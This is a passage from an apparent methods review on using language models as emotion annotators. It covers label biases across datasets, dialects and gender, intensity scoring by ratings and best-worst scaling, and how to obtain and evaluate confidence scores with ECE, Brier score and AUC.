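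The most common false alarm was anticipation. The models wrongly reported it in 24% (Mistral-Nemo) to 53% (Gemma-2-2B) of the roughly 2,700 scenes without it. In one such scene, a woman in a café worries about what she would say if she joined a lively group. The annotators chose only fear, while the model added anticipation and sadness. Kotaprolu and colleagues call this pattern over-prediction, but a model with many false alarms may not report an emotion too often overall, because it may miss as many real cases.

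### Fear in arguments

Greschner and Klinger (2025), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, asked German readers which emotion, if any, they felt on reading 300 short arguments for statements such as "sharks can get cancer". Fear made up less than 2% of the answers, even when write-in answers of uncertainty were counted as fear. GPT-4o-mini, choosing zero-shot from a list of ten emotions and "no emotion", had a recall of 0.68 for fear but a precision of 0.11, so about nine in ten of its fear labels were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B overreported anger instead, with a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.28.

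The readers' agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.04), so their labels are a poor standard for any single argument. The labels are better evidence of how common fear was overall, because so few readers reported it. GPT-4o-mini labelled both the argument about sharks and an argument that driving barefoot is illegal as fear, but all three readers of each reported no emotion. Greschner and Klinger suggest that the model assigned fear because of words such as "cancer" and "accident", without accounting for whether the danger was hypothetical or concerned someone else.

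The form of the question had an even larger effect. For half of the arguments, most readers felt some emotion. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-4o-mini found emotion in about 90% of all the arguments when it chose from the list, but in only about 18% when the prompt asked whether the argument contained emotion. The list prompt asked for the "most present emotion a reader would feel", which implies that there is one, even though "no emotion" was an option. Such wording may be part of why a model reports emotion too often.

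### Do models depend on emotion words?

The leading explanation for these patterns is that models do well when the words name the emotion and badly when the reader has to infer it from context. On GoEmotions, the models' answers correlated most strongly with the annotators' for gratitude (0.63 to 0.76) and love (0.51 to 0.66), which people often express with words like "thanks" and "love". The correlation was lowest for nervousness and realization (0.06 to 0.18).

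Inoshita and colleagues tested this with a lexical transparency score, which averages two measures. The first is how similar an emotion's name is to the texts people gave that label, measured with a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The second is the share of those texts that contain at least one word linked to the emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a standard word list. Before averaging, they rescaled each measure so that the lowest-scoring emotion got 0 and the highest-scoring got 1.

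Models tended to match the annotators better on labels with higher transparency scores (rank correlation 0.51 across the 28 labels). The average correlation between models and annotators was 0.47 for the five most transparent labels (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval).

With only 28 labels, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The word-list part alone had a correlation of only 0.28, which could be chance, while the similarity part had a correlation of 0.42. This is a problem for the explanation, because the word list measures more directly whether a text contains emotion words. However, the lexicon covers only Plutchik's eight emotions and general positive and negative feeling, so it suits many of the 28 labels badly. Inoshita and colleagues also didn't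 account for how well the annotators agreed on each emotion. If people agree more about gratitude than about realization, any model will match them better on gratitude, whether or not it depends on the word "thanks".

Bommana and colleagues' scenes test this explanation more directly because they contain no explicit emotion words. GPT-5.5 found only 36% of the gratitude in them, which fits the explanation. The results for joy fit too. EmoScene also excludes words for feelings but includes smiles and laughter, and every model identified joy well. Bommana and colleagues banned smiles as well, and GPT-5.5 found only 20% of the joy in their scenes. The comparison is rough because the models differ and EmoScene has no relief, pride or gratitude to confuse with joy. Bommana and colleagues' two annotators also agreed slightly less often on the positive emotion in a scene (83.9%) than on the negative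 one (88.5%).

Fear is an exception, since GPT-5.5 found 88% of the fear in these scenes, with 91% precision, although none of them named it. Models can evidently infer some emotions from a situation alone. Fear may be easier to infer because a threat narrows the possible reactions more than good news does. Good news can bring joy, relief, pride, gratitude or excitement, and choosing among them depends on details such as whether someone helped.

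The transparency score therefore gives a reasonable first guess about which emotions a model will label poorly, but a small labelled sample is a better guide. Inoshita and colleagues recommend human validation for any emotion on which the model's correlation with annotators is below 0.3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini could label only 12 of the 28 categories unchecked.

### Languages, dialects and identity

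In *MultiSoc-4D*, models labeled Bengali posts "neutral" or "other" almost 1.3 times as often as people did. They reported sarcasm at a quarter of the human rate and hateful content at a fifth. In English, most models used "neutral" too rarely, but the label sets and models also differed, so language may not explain the reversal. Greschner and Klinger's German results can't isolate the effect of language either, because the arguments they used differ from Reddit comments in more than language. A fair test would compare similar texts in both languages with the same label set.

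The evidence on dialect is stronger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Only African American annotators who spoke AAVE provided the reference labels for that half. GPT- and BERT-based models falsely reported anger more than twice as often on those tweets as on the rest. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on those tweets, compared with 25% on the rest.

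Profanity seems to be part of the reason. AAVE uses some swear words as intensifiers or almost as pronouns, as in "I divorced his ass". Emotion labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak AAVE followed these features more closely than the AAVE speakers' labels did. If Dorn and colleagues had used the annotators who didn't speak AAVE for the reference labels, much of the models' bias would have looked like accuracy. Only three annotators spoke AAVE, so the exact rates are uncertain, but that small number is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

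Results on gender are mixed. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) compared the emotions that models inferred from captions describing a man or a woman. Answers from GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA differed significantly by gender for at least one emotion, while those from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA did not. When researchers test many emotions, one or two will usually show a significant difference by chance, so a difference on a single emotion is weak evidence of bias.

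*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that many classifiers made more errors on men's writing than on women's. When five human readers per text guessed the emotion behind 1,001 accounts of events, they were also wrong more often for male writers (27.8%) than for female writers (23.6%). A majority vote didn't remove the gap (23.4% against 18.2%), so a model trained or scored on readers' labels could inherit it.

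A persona in the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama recognised emotions less accurately with personas from under-represented groups than with personas from majority groups, and the gap grew when a persona combined several under-represented identities. This is a reason to leave demographic details out of the annotator's persona unless the study is about them.

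### The order of the labels

Inoshita and colleagues' prompt listed the 27 emotions in the same alphabetical order for every comment, with neutral last. In their full results, most of the extra labels came from the first half of the list. For every 100 comments, GPT-5.4-mini gave about 64 extra labels from the first 14 emotions (admiration to excitement), Claude gave 74 and Llama gave 95. For the other 13 emotions (fear to surprise), the figures were about 6, 5 and 19.

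This could be a coincidence of alphabetical order, since broad labels such as annoyance, approval and disapproval all come early. It also differs from Ibrahim and Zaki's finding that models chose the first option less often than it was correct, though their tasks allowed only one answer. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) studied the order of questions rather than labels, for offensive language and hate speech. Asking the offensive language question first affected GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-4o-mini, so an order effect measured on one model may not apply to another. Measuring how much of the bias toward disapproval comes from its position, eleventh of 28 labels, would require shuffling the list.

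### From label bias to wrong totals

Suppose that 10% of the texts in a collection express anger. A model detects 80% of them and wrongly reports anger in 10% of the other texts. The share of texts it labels anger is:

0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 8% + 9% = 17%

The model correctly labels anger as present or absent in 89% of the texts, but it reports anger in 70% more texts than actually contain it. Most of the texts contain no anger, so even a low error rate on them produces many false positives.

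With the same two error rates, the bias depends on how common anger is:

| True share of anger | 5% | 10% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the model reports | 13.5% | 17% | 24% | 33% | 45% |

The model over-reports anger when it is rare and under-reports it when it is common, even though it labels any given text the same way. This may be one reason why biases measured on one dataset often fail to appear on another. It also makes real trends look smaller than they are. If anger doubled from 10% to 20% of texts, the model would report a rise from 17% to 24%.

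If researchers know the detection rate and the false positive rate, for instance from a sample that people have checked, they can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. Subtracting a fixed bias of 7 points would also give 10%, but it would change the 24% in the next column to 17%, when the true rate is 20%. For several emotions at once, the same method uses the whole confusion matrix.

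The formula magnifies errors in the reported share, especially when the model can barely tell the emotion from others. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes 1.4 points in the corrected share. If the detection rate were only 20%, as it might be for anger if the model labels most anger as frustration, the same error would become 10 points at the same false positive rate.

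The correction also fails when the error rates come from texts unlike the ones being corrected. Suppose 10% of tweets express anger in each of two equally large groups, one in General American English and one in AAVE. A model that detects 80% of the anger in both but has SpanEmo's false positive rates of 25% and 60% would report 30.5% anger in the first group and 62% in the second. Correcting with the average false positive rate, 42.5%, gives the right answer of 10% for the two groups together, but −32% for General American English and 52% for AAVE when applied to each separately. A researcher would notice that the negative number is impossible, but could mistake the 52% for a real result. Researchers therefore need separate error rates for each group, based on labels from annotators who understand how its members write.

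Even a perfect correction of the total doesn't change the individual labels. In the first example, 9 of every 17 texts labelled anger don't express anger, and the formula can't show which ones.

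## Intensity scores and what they measure

Researchers need an intensity score when they study how strong an emotion is, for example to follow whether anger about a policy grows or fades. The score might also help them find individual wrong labels, if models make fewer mistakes on strong emotions than on weak ones. Both uses depend on what the score measures, which depends partly on how researchers ask for it.

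### Ratings, comparisons and best-worst scaling

The simplest way to measure an emotion's intensity is to ask for a rating on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. People favour different parts of the scale, and one person's standard may drift as they read more texts. If the scale starts at 1, a 1 can mean a weak emotion or none at all.

It is easier to say which of two texts is angrier. Paired comparison asks this about every pair in a collection, but 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs. Best-worst scaling needs far fewer judgements. The annotator sees four texts and picks the one with the most of an emotion and the one with the least, which settles five of the six pairs among them. Each text appears in several groups of four, and its score is:

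score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

Suppose an annotator compares the anger in five texts. There are five ways to show four of them at a time, so each text appears four times:

| Text | Chosen as most angry | Chosen as least angry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He lied to my face for a year" | 4 | 0 | (4 − 0) / 4 = 1 |
| "My neighbour blocked my drive and laughed" | 1 | 0 | (1 − 0) / 4 = 0.25 |
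| "They got my order wrong again" | 0 | 0 | (0 − 0) / 4 = 0 |
| "The bus was two minutes late" | 0 | 1 | (0 − 1) / 4 = −0.25 |
| "The meeting is at three" | 0 | 4 | (0 − 4) / 4 = −1 |

Best-worst scores rank texts only relative to others in the same collection. In a collection of mild complaints, the strongest one could still score 1. Researchers therefore can't compare scores from two collections unless they put texts from both into the same comparison groups.

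### Which method works best with a model

In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method matters for models too. They had GPT-3.5 score the intensity of joy, anger, fear or sadness in 7,102 tweets that crowd workers had already scored by best-worst scaling.

| Method | Requests per 1,000 tweets | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10, one tweet at a time | 1,000 | 0.62 |
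| Rating from 0 to 10, four tweets at a time | 250 | 0.66 |
| Best-worst scaling | 2,000 | 0.78 |
| Paired comparison (on 200 tweets per emotion) | 499,500 | 0.77 |

The ratings in the table come from prompts that described the levels of the scale in words. Ratings of single tweets on a scale from 0 to 1 without descriptions had a correlation below 0.2 for every emotion. But when GPT-3.5 rated four tweets at once on that scale, the correlation reached 0.64. Seeing other tweets for comparison seems to have mattered more than the choice of scale.

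The test favours best-worst scaling because the human scores came from the same method. Bagdon and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the same groups of four that the workers had seen. If a tweet was grouped with furious tweets, its anger score would fall for both the workers and the model. With new groups, and 50% more of them, the correlation was 0.76, so the shared groups explain only a little of the advantage.

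A second experiment gave the opposite result. It used 1,250 news headlines that six people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. When GPT-3.5 rated all six emotions in one answer, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.61 with the human scores, against 0.57 for best-worst scaling. (Bagdon and colleagues report 0.73 and 0.69, which seem to be averages over only four of the emotions.) In both experiments, GPT-3.5's scores correlated better with the human scores when it used the same method as the human annotators. Most of the headlines had low human ratings, and best-worst scaling can't reproduce that because it always centres the scores on the middle of the scale.

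Bagdon and colleagues still recommend best-worst scaling for new collections, since earlier research found that human annotators are more consistent with it than with ratings. This is good advice for ranking texts within one collection. A study comparing how angry people were in two different years needs to measure the level of anger as well as rank the texts, so ratings or best-worst groups that mix texts from both years suit it better.

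The experiments made around 200,000 comparison requests and cost only about €125 in total. A RoBERTa model trained on GPT-3.5's best-worst scores correlated at 0.74 with human scores on new tweets, compared with 0.78 for one trained on the human scores. Using six times as many groups raised the first correlation only to 0.75.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may rate single texts much better. Its errors fit the pattern of relying on emotion words. Among the 40 tweets where it and people disagreed most, GPT-3.5 mostly gave higher scores than people when the tweet named the emotion (14 of 21) and lower scores when it did not (13 of 19).

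### Best-worst choices among 28 emotions

Scoring texts this way for every emotion in a long list takes many requests. In *Training-Free Text Emotion Tagging via LLM-Based Best-Worst Scaling*, Christ and Amiriparian (2026) instead showed the model one text with a few emotions, always including neutral, and asked which emotion the author was most and least likely to have felt. With the 28 labels of GoEmotions, this takes 24 requests per comment.

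They then combined the choices by simulating annotators. Each simulated annotator starts at a random emotion, tends to move to emotions that the model preferred over the current one, and eventually stops and selects one emotion, sometimes followed by others. An emotion's score is the share of 100 simulated annotators that selected it.

Christ and Amiriparian compared four methods on 5,000 GoEmotions comments, using open OLMo 2 models. These are the results for the largest, with 32 billion parameters:

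| Method | AUC | Calibration error | Requests | Estimated GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 scores in one answer | 0.74 | 0.09 | 5,000 | 64 |
| A separate question for each emotion | 0.78 | 0.21 | 140,000 | 43 |
| Best-worst scaling of texts | 0.81 | 0.44 | 280,000 | 282 |
| Best-worst scaling of emotions | 0.81 | 0.06 | 120,000 | 61 |

AUC is the chance that a comment annotators labeled with an emotion gets a higher score for that emotion than a comment they didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of comments at each score that had the label.

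The two best-worst methods rank comments equally well, but the scores from comparing texts are at the wrong level. They average about 50% for every emotion, however rare. If comments have between one and two labels each, the average emotion applies to only 4% to 7% of them, so the scores would be 43 to 46 points too high. The measured error was 44 points. The simulations correct the level without improving the ranking. When Christ and Amiriparian replaced the simulations with simple counting, AUC was slightly higher (0.82), but the calibration error rose to 0.44.

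The advantage also depended on model size, as separate questions ranked the comments better with the two smaller models. The study reports no correlations with human intensity scores because GoEmotions records only whether an annotator chose an emotion. The new method estimates how likely people are to choose gratitude, not how grateful the writer sounds.

### Arousal is not the intensity of an emotion

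Inoshita and colleagues had their four zero-shot models rate 2,000 EmoBank sentences from 1 to 5 for valence, arousal and dominance. These are the correlations with the average human ratings:

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
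| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The models judge how pleasant a sentence sounds (valence) far better than how excited (arousal) or in control it sounds. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since words such as "lovely" and "awful" indicate valence more directly than arousal. Some of the gap may have other causes. They chose the sentences partly to cover the range of valence, which probably raises the correlation for valence, and no model can match arousal ratings closely if people disagree about them.

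Arousal is how agitated someone is, whatever the emotion, while intensity is the strength of one named emotion. "I haven't got out of bed since she died" expresses intense sadness and very little arousal. A text about leaving home might express strong sadness and mild excitement, which gives it two intensity scores but only one arousal rating. The 0.34 therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.4-mini judges intensity.

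### Agreement on named emotions

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) measured the intensity of named emotions directly. Fluent speakers of 28 languages rated each emotion in a text from 0 (absent) to 3 (high), and the team tested models on the ten languages with enough annotators per text. In English, the scores from prompted open models correlated with the human scores at 0.44 (Llama 3.3) to 0.56 (Qwen2.5), excluding an older, much weaker model. RemBERT, a small model fine-tuned on the human scores, reached 0.64. The gap was wider in Russian, where RemBERT reached 0.88 and the best prompted model 0.62. The prompts for naming emotions included eight worked examples, and the intensity prompts may have too, so these results may not be zero-shot.

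The intensity track of a public competition used much of the same data. The best correlations ranged from 0.65 for Algerian Arabic to 0.93 for Russian, with 0.84 for English (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*). One team came first in ten of the eleven languages by combining GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, two of which it had fine-tuned. The team used training data, so its scores don't show what a researcher will get from one zero-shot prompt.

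These correlations are weaker evidence about intensity than they seem, because they include texts where the emotion is absent. Suppose that 30% of texts express fear and that its strength is 1, 2 or 3 equally often. A system that rated every fearful text 2 and every other text 0 would have a correlation of 0.90 with the human scores, without distinguishing worry from terror. Calculating the correlation only on texts where people found the emotion would test how well the system rates intensity.

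The human scores are also biased upward, because the organisers averaged the annotators' ratings and rounded up. If four annotators choose 1 and one chooses 2, the average is 1.2 and the final score is 2. A model that answers 1, as most of the annotators did, is then one point below the final score.

### How ratings fail

A single statistic can hide a serious fault. Suppose that people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three models rate the same texts:

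| | Ratings | Correlation | Mean difference | Average error | Spread, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Model B | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Model C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Model A ranks the texts perfectly but rates them at the wrong level. Only the mean difference identifies this error, because model A's correlation is perfect and its average error is the same as that of model C, which has the right level but the wrong order. Model B has the lowest average error of the three, but it bunches its ratings in the middle. This shows in its spread (the standard deviation of its ratings divided by that of people's ratings). Counting how often it gives each rating would also reveal the bunching, since a model that answers 3 or 4 nine times in ten is effectively using only two points of a 1-to-5 scale.

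Qwen3-8B was like model B on EmoBank, with the lowest average error of the four models and the lowest correlations. Its ratings had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34 on the three dimensions, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the human ratings. If the human ratings roughly follow bell curves, giving every sentence the human average would be off by about 0.38 to 0.54 points on average. The four models' errors, 0.41 to 0.55, were no better.

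In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people and eight model variants, including several versions of GPT-4, to rate the emotional intensity of 25 sentences. The sentences ranged from a dry report on customer satisfaction to a description of a man dancing around in euphoria. The people gave significantly higher ratings than the models did, but agreed with one another less.

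A difference in level between human and model ratings is not enough to support Bojić and colleagues' conclusion that human expertise remains essential for judging emotional intensity. Intensity has no natural unit, and most of their annotators were academics with PhDs, so other readers might have used the scale differently. If the gap is about the same for every text, researchers can measure it on a small labelled sample and correct the model's ratings. The gap distorts results when a study mixes human and model ratings or counts the texts rated 4 or higher.

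The level can also change with the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, score texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature, such as the number of points or whether the scale included negative numbers, moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. About 20% of texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds. Some of this is rounding, since a three-point scale cannot record a score of 0.3. Describing the criteria in detail did not help.

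Jo and colleagues tested sentiment, political leaning and toxicity, not emotion intensity, but toxicity was the most sensitive of the three and the only one that runs from none to a lot, as intensity does. Sensitivity to negative numbers makes sense for such a scale, because −5 suggests the opposite of toxicity, while 0 suggests only its absence. Researchers who want to follow anger over time should therefore keep the scale fixed, along with the model and the prompt.

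### Can intensity check a label?

Intensity scores could help find wrong labels because weak emotions usually leave less evidence in the text than strong ones and are close to neutral, so they are easy to miss. People's ratings of confidence and intensity also tend to rise together, as Troiano and colleagues found when students judged whether sentences were emotional.

That argument works best for mistakes between an emotion and neutral. It is much weaker for mistakes between two emotions, because a text can express strong feeling without making clear whether the writer is angry or afraid. All five readers mislabelled the account of the early labour as fear. A model that did the same would probably rate the fear as intense, and that high score would make the wrong label look reliable.

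Christ and Amiriparian's results offer some indirect evidence. When the 32-billion-parameter model compared comments for an emotion, comments that annotators had labelled with that emotion scored higher than comments without the label 81% of the time. The comparisons therefore clearly carry information about labels, but most comments without a given label are easy to rule out. The scores would probably do worse at checking comments that a model has already labelled joy, where a researcher has to separate real joy from relief, gratitude and excitement.

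When GPT-4's five runs on a text tied on an appraisal rating, Ruder and colleagues used the model's intensity rating to choose between the tied values. The results were almost identical to those from choosing at random.

This null result provides little evidence about checking labels, because the ties were between appraisal ratings. The intensity question was about the emotion, so the answer gives no obvious reason to prefer one appraisal rating over another, such as for how sudden the event was. Even knowing which labels were right would have helped very little, since the average appraisal error was 1.21 when GPT-4's label was right and 1.24 when it was wrong.

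The same data could directly test whether intensity predicts accuracy, since the writers reported their own emotions. Ruder and colleagues give the overall accuracy of GPT-4's labels, about 55%, but not the accuracy at each intensity level. If labels with an intensity of 5 were right 70% of the time and those with an intensity of 2 only 35%, intensity would help reviewers choose which texts to check.

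Such a test must examine each emotion separately as well as all of them together. Suppose that a model's fear labels have an average intensity of 4 and are right 90% of the time, while its annoyance labels average 2 and are right half the time. Intensity would then seem to predict accuracy even if, within each emotion, high-intensity labels were wrong as often as low-intensity ones. In that case, the score would add no information about accuracy beyond what the researcher could infer from the label.

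## How confidence is obtained and how calibration is measured

A confidence score is meant to measure directly how likely a label is to be right. Researchers can ask the model for a score, look up the probability it assigned to the label, or run the prompt several times and count how often the label repeats. An intensity score describes the text, so it is at best indirect evidence that a label may be wrong.

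| Signal | Extra cost | Where researchers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few more words per answer | Any model |
| Token probability | Almost none | Open models and some commercial ones |
| Sampling consistency | Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one | Any model, though some don't allow a choice of temperature |

### Getting token probabilities and repeated runs

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the logarithm of the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), along with up to five likely alternatives. A value of −0.105, for example, means a probability of 0.90. Five alternatives can't cover a list of 28 emotions, and a long label may take several tokens.

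A model usually assigns some probability to words outside the label set. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) divides each option's probability by the total for all the options. If joy has 0.60, love has 0.15 and the other 0.25 goes to words outside the set, joy's adjusted probability is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

Many newer commercial models no longer provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them or set the temperature only when reasoning is off, which is possible with GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores the setting that requests token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, a user reports that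 Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Measuring sampling consistency requires no special access, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. A model that returns sadness 70% of the time in the long run could easily return it only five times in ten runs, or as many as nine. With GPT-6 Astra, researchers also can't raise the temperature to make the runs vary more.

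### Where the stated number comes from

A model generates a stated confidence of "95" the same way it generates the label "anger", by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. The number need not match the probability the model assigned to "anger". For example, the model could generate "anger" with a token probability of 0.55 and then output a confidence of 95%.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence, mostly on trivia questions. They found that the model evaluates its answer just after writing it, before it reaches the request for a confidence rating, and later retrieves that evaluation. Copying the internal state that followed a low-confidence answer into a question with a high-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the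 same. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One internal pattern tracked how often a model answered a question correctly and another tracked its stated confidence, but the two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

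The prompt also mattered. In a second comparison by Miao and Ungar, the patterns for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same answer. This is a reason to test asking for confidence separately in emotion annotation. However, the questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and choosing an emotion may involve much less work that could interfere with the rating.

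### Why the numbers bunch near the top

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 90 or higher. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that 97.7% of a small Gemma model's ratings were at the top of the scale, although only 57% of its answers were right. Researchers can't use such ratings to tell one answer from another (*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, 2026).

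Training probably contributes to this overconfidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their feedback may teach models to state high confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced part of the effect in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components that raised the stated confidence in wrong answers. Adjusting those components greatly reduced the overconfidence, but researchers can do that only with open models.

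*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the habit of stating high confidence is hard to train away. Three open models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics questions. When one of them was then rewarded for accurate confidence, it could learn only from the values it stated, and it rarely stated low ones. Its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

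### ECE, the Brier score and the area under the curve

Suppose that a model labels 200 comments and states its confidence in each label:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The mean confidence is 0.87 and the accuracy is 0.67. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each group:

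ECE = Σ (labels in group / all labels) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.20. This equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy because the model is overconfident in every group. If the model were overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, the ECE would be larger than that difference.

When a model gives many different confidence scores, researchers have to sort them into ranges, which can hide calibration errors. Suppose one range holds ten labels at 0.81, all right, and ten at 0.89, seven of them right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero, even though the higher-confidence labels are less accurate. Gaps are also unreliable when a range holds few labels. With 20 labels, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

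The Brier score avoids groups by taking the squared error for each label, where y is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = Σ (confidence − y)² / number of labels

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong label scores 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95 but only 0.36 at 0.60. The 200 labels average 0.264. A model gets the best expected score when its confidence equals its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a confidence of 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, and a confidence of 0.95 gives 0.27.

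The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the right labels and what share of the wrong labels score above it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 134 right and 66 wrong labels form 8,844 pairs. The right label has higher confidence in 2,871 of them, and 3,942 are ties:

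AUC = (2,871 + 3,942 / 2) / 8,844 ≈ 0.55

Checking the 80 labels with confidence below 0.95 would find 30 of the 66 errors, barely more than the roughly 26 expected from checking 80 labels chosen at random.

### A calibrated score can be useless

The same 200 labels show how far the measures can diverge when the scores change:

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.55 |
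| 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 corrected to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.55 |
| 0.67 for every label | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for right labels and 0.20 for wrong ones | 0.54 | 0.342 | 1.00 |

A model that gives every label a confidence of 0.67 is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores can't help anyone find an error. The scores in the last row are far too low but identify every error. Researchers can correct the overall level of the scores with a small labelled sample, as they can for intensity scores, and the AUC doesn't change as long as the correction keeps the scores in the same order.

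*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar split when it compared a model's stated confidence in its forecasts with an estimate from its internal state. The two had almost the same AUC (0.756 and 0.758), but the internal estimate was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

### Which signal discriminates best

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities did better than stated confidence, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

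Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. A stated confidence of 90 may therefore be closer to meaning "I would give this answer" than "this answer has a 90% chance of being right". This difference could matter a great deal for annotation, because an emotion label can be defensible without being the one most people would choose.

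The advantage of token probabilities may disappear when the model reasons first. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is anger", the model will write "anger" next with a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues noticed this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were slightly worse calibrated. By contrast, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models on tasks that included classifying sentiment and news, and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same items.

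One comparison is weaker evidence for sampling consistency than its figures suggest. On 1,000 trivia questions, Cacioli reports an AUC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.999 for ten repeated runs. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires the answer key. Someone annotating new texts can count only how many answers agree. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model got 36% wrong in all ten runs, and agreement would not reveal these errors if the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

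### What the scale asks

ECE and the Brier score need probabilities, but Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Dividing by 5 turns a 4 into 0.80 and a 1 into 0.20. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 turns a 4 into 0.75 and a 1 into 0. Neither conversion is more correct, because the prompt didn't define what a 4 means. If labels rated 4 are right 75% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated for that rating under the second conversion and overconfident under the first. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it needs no conversion.

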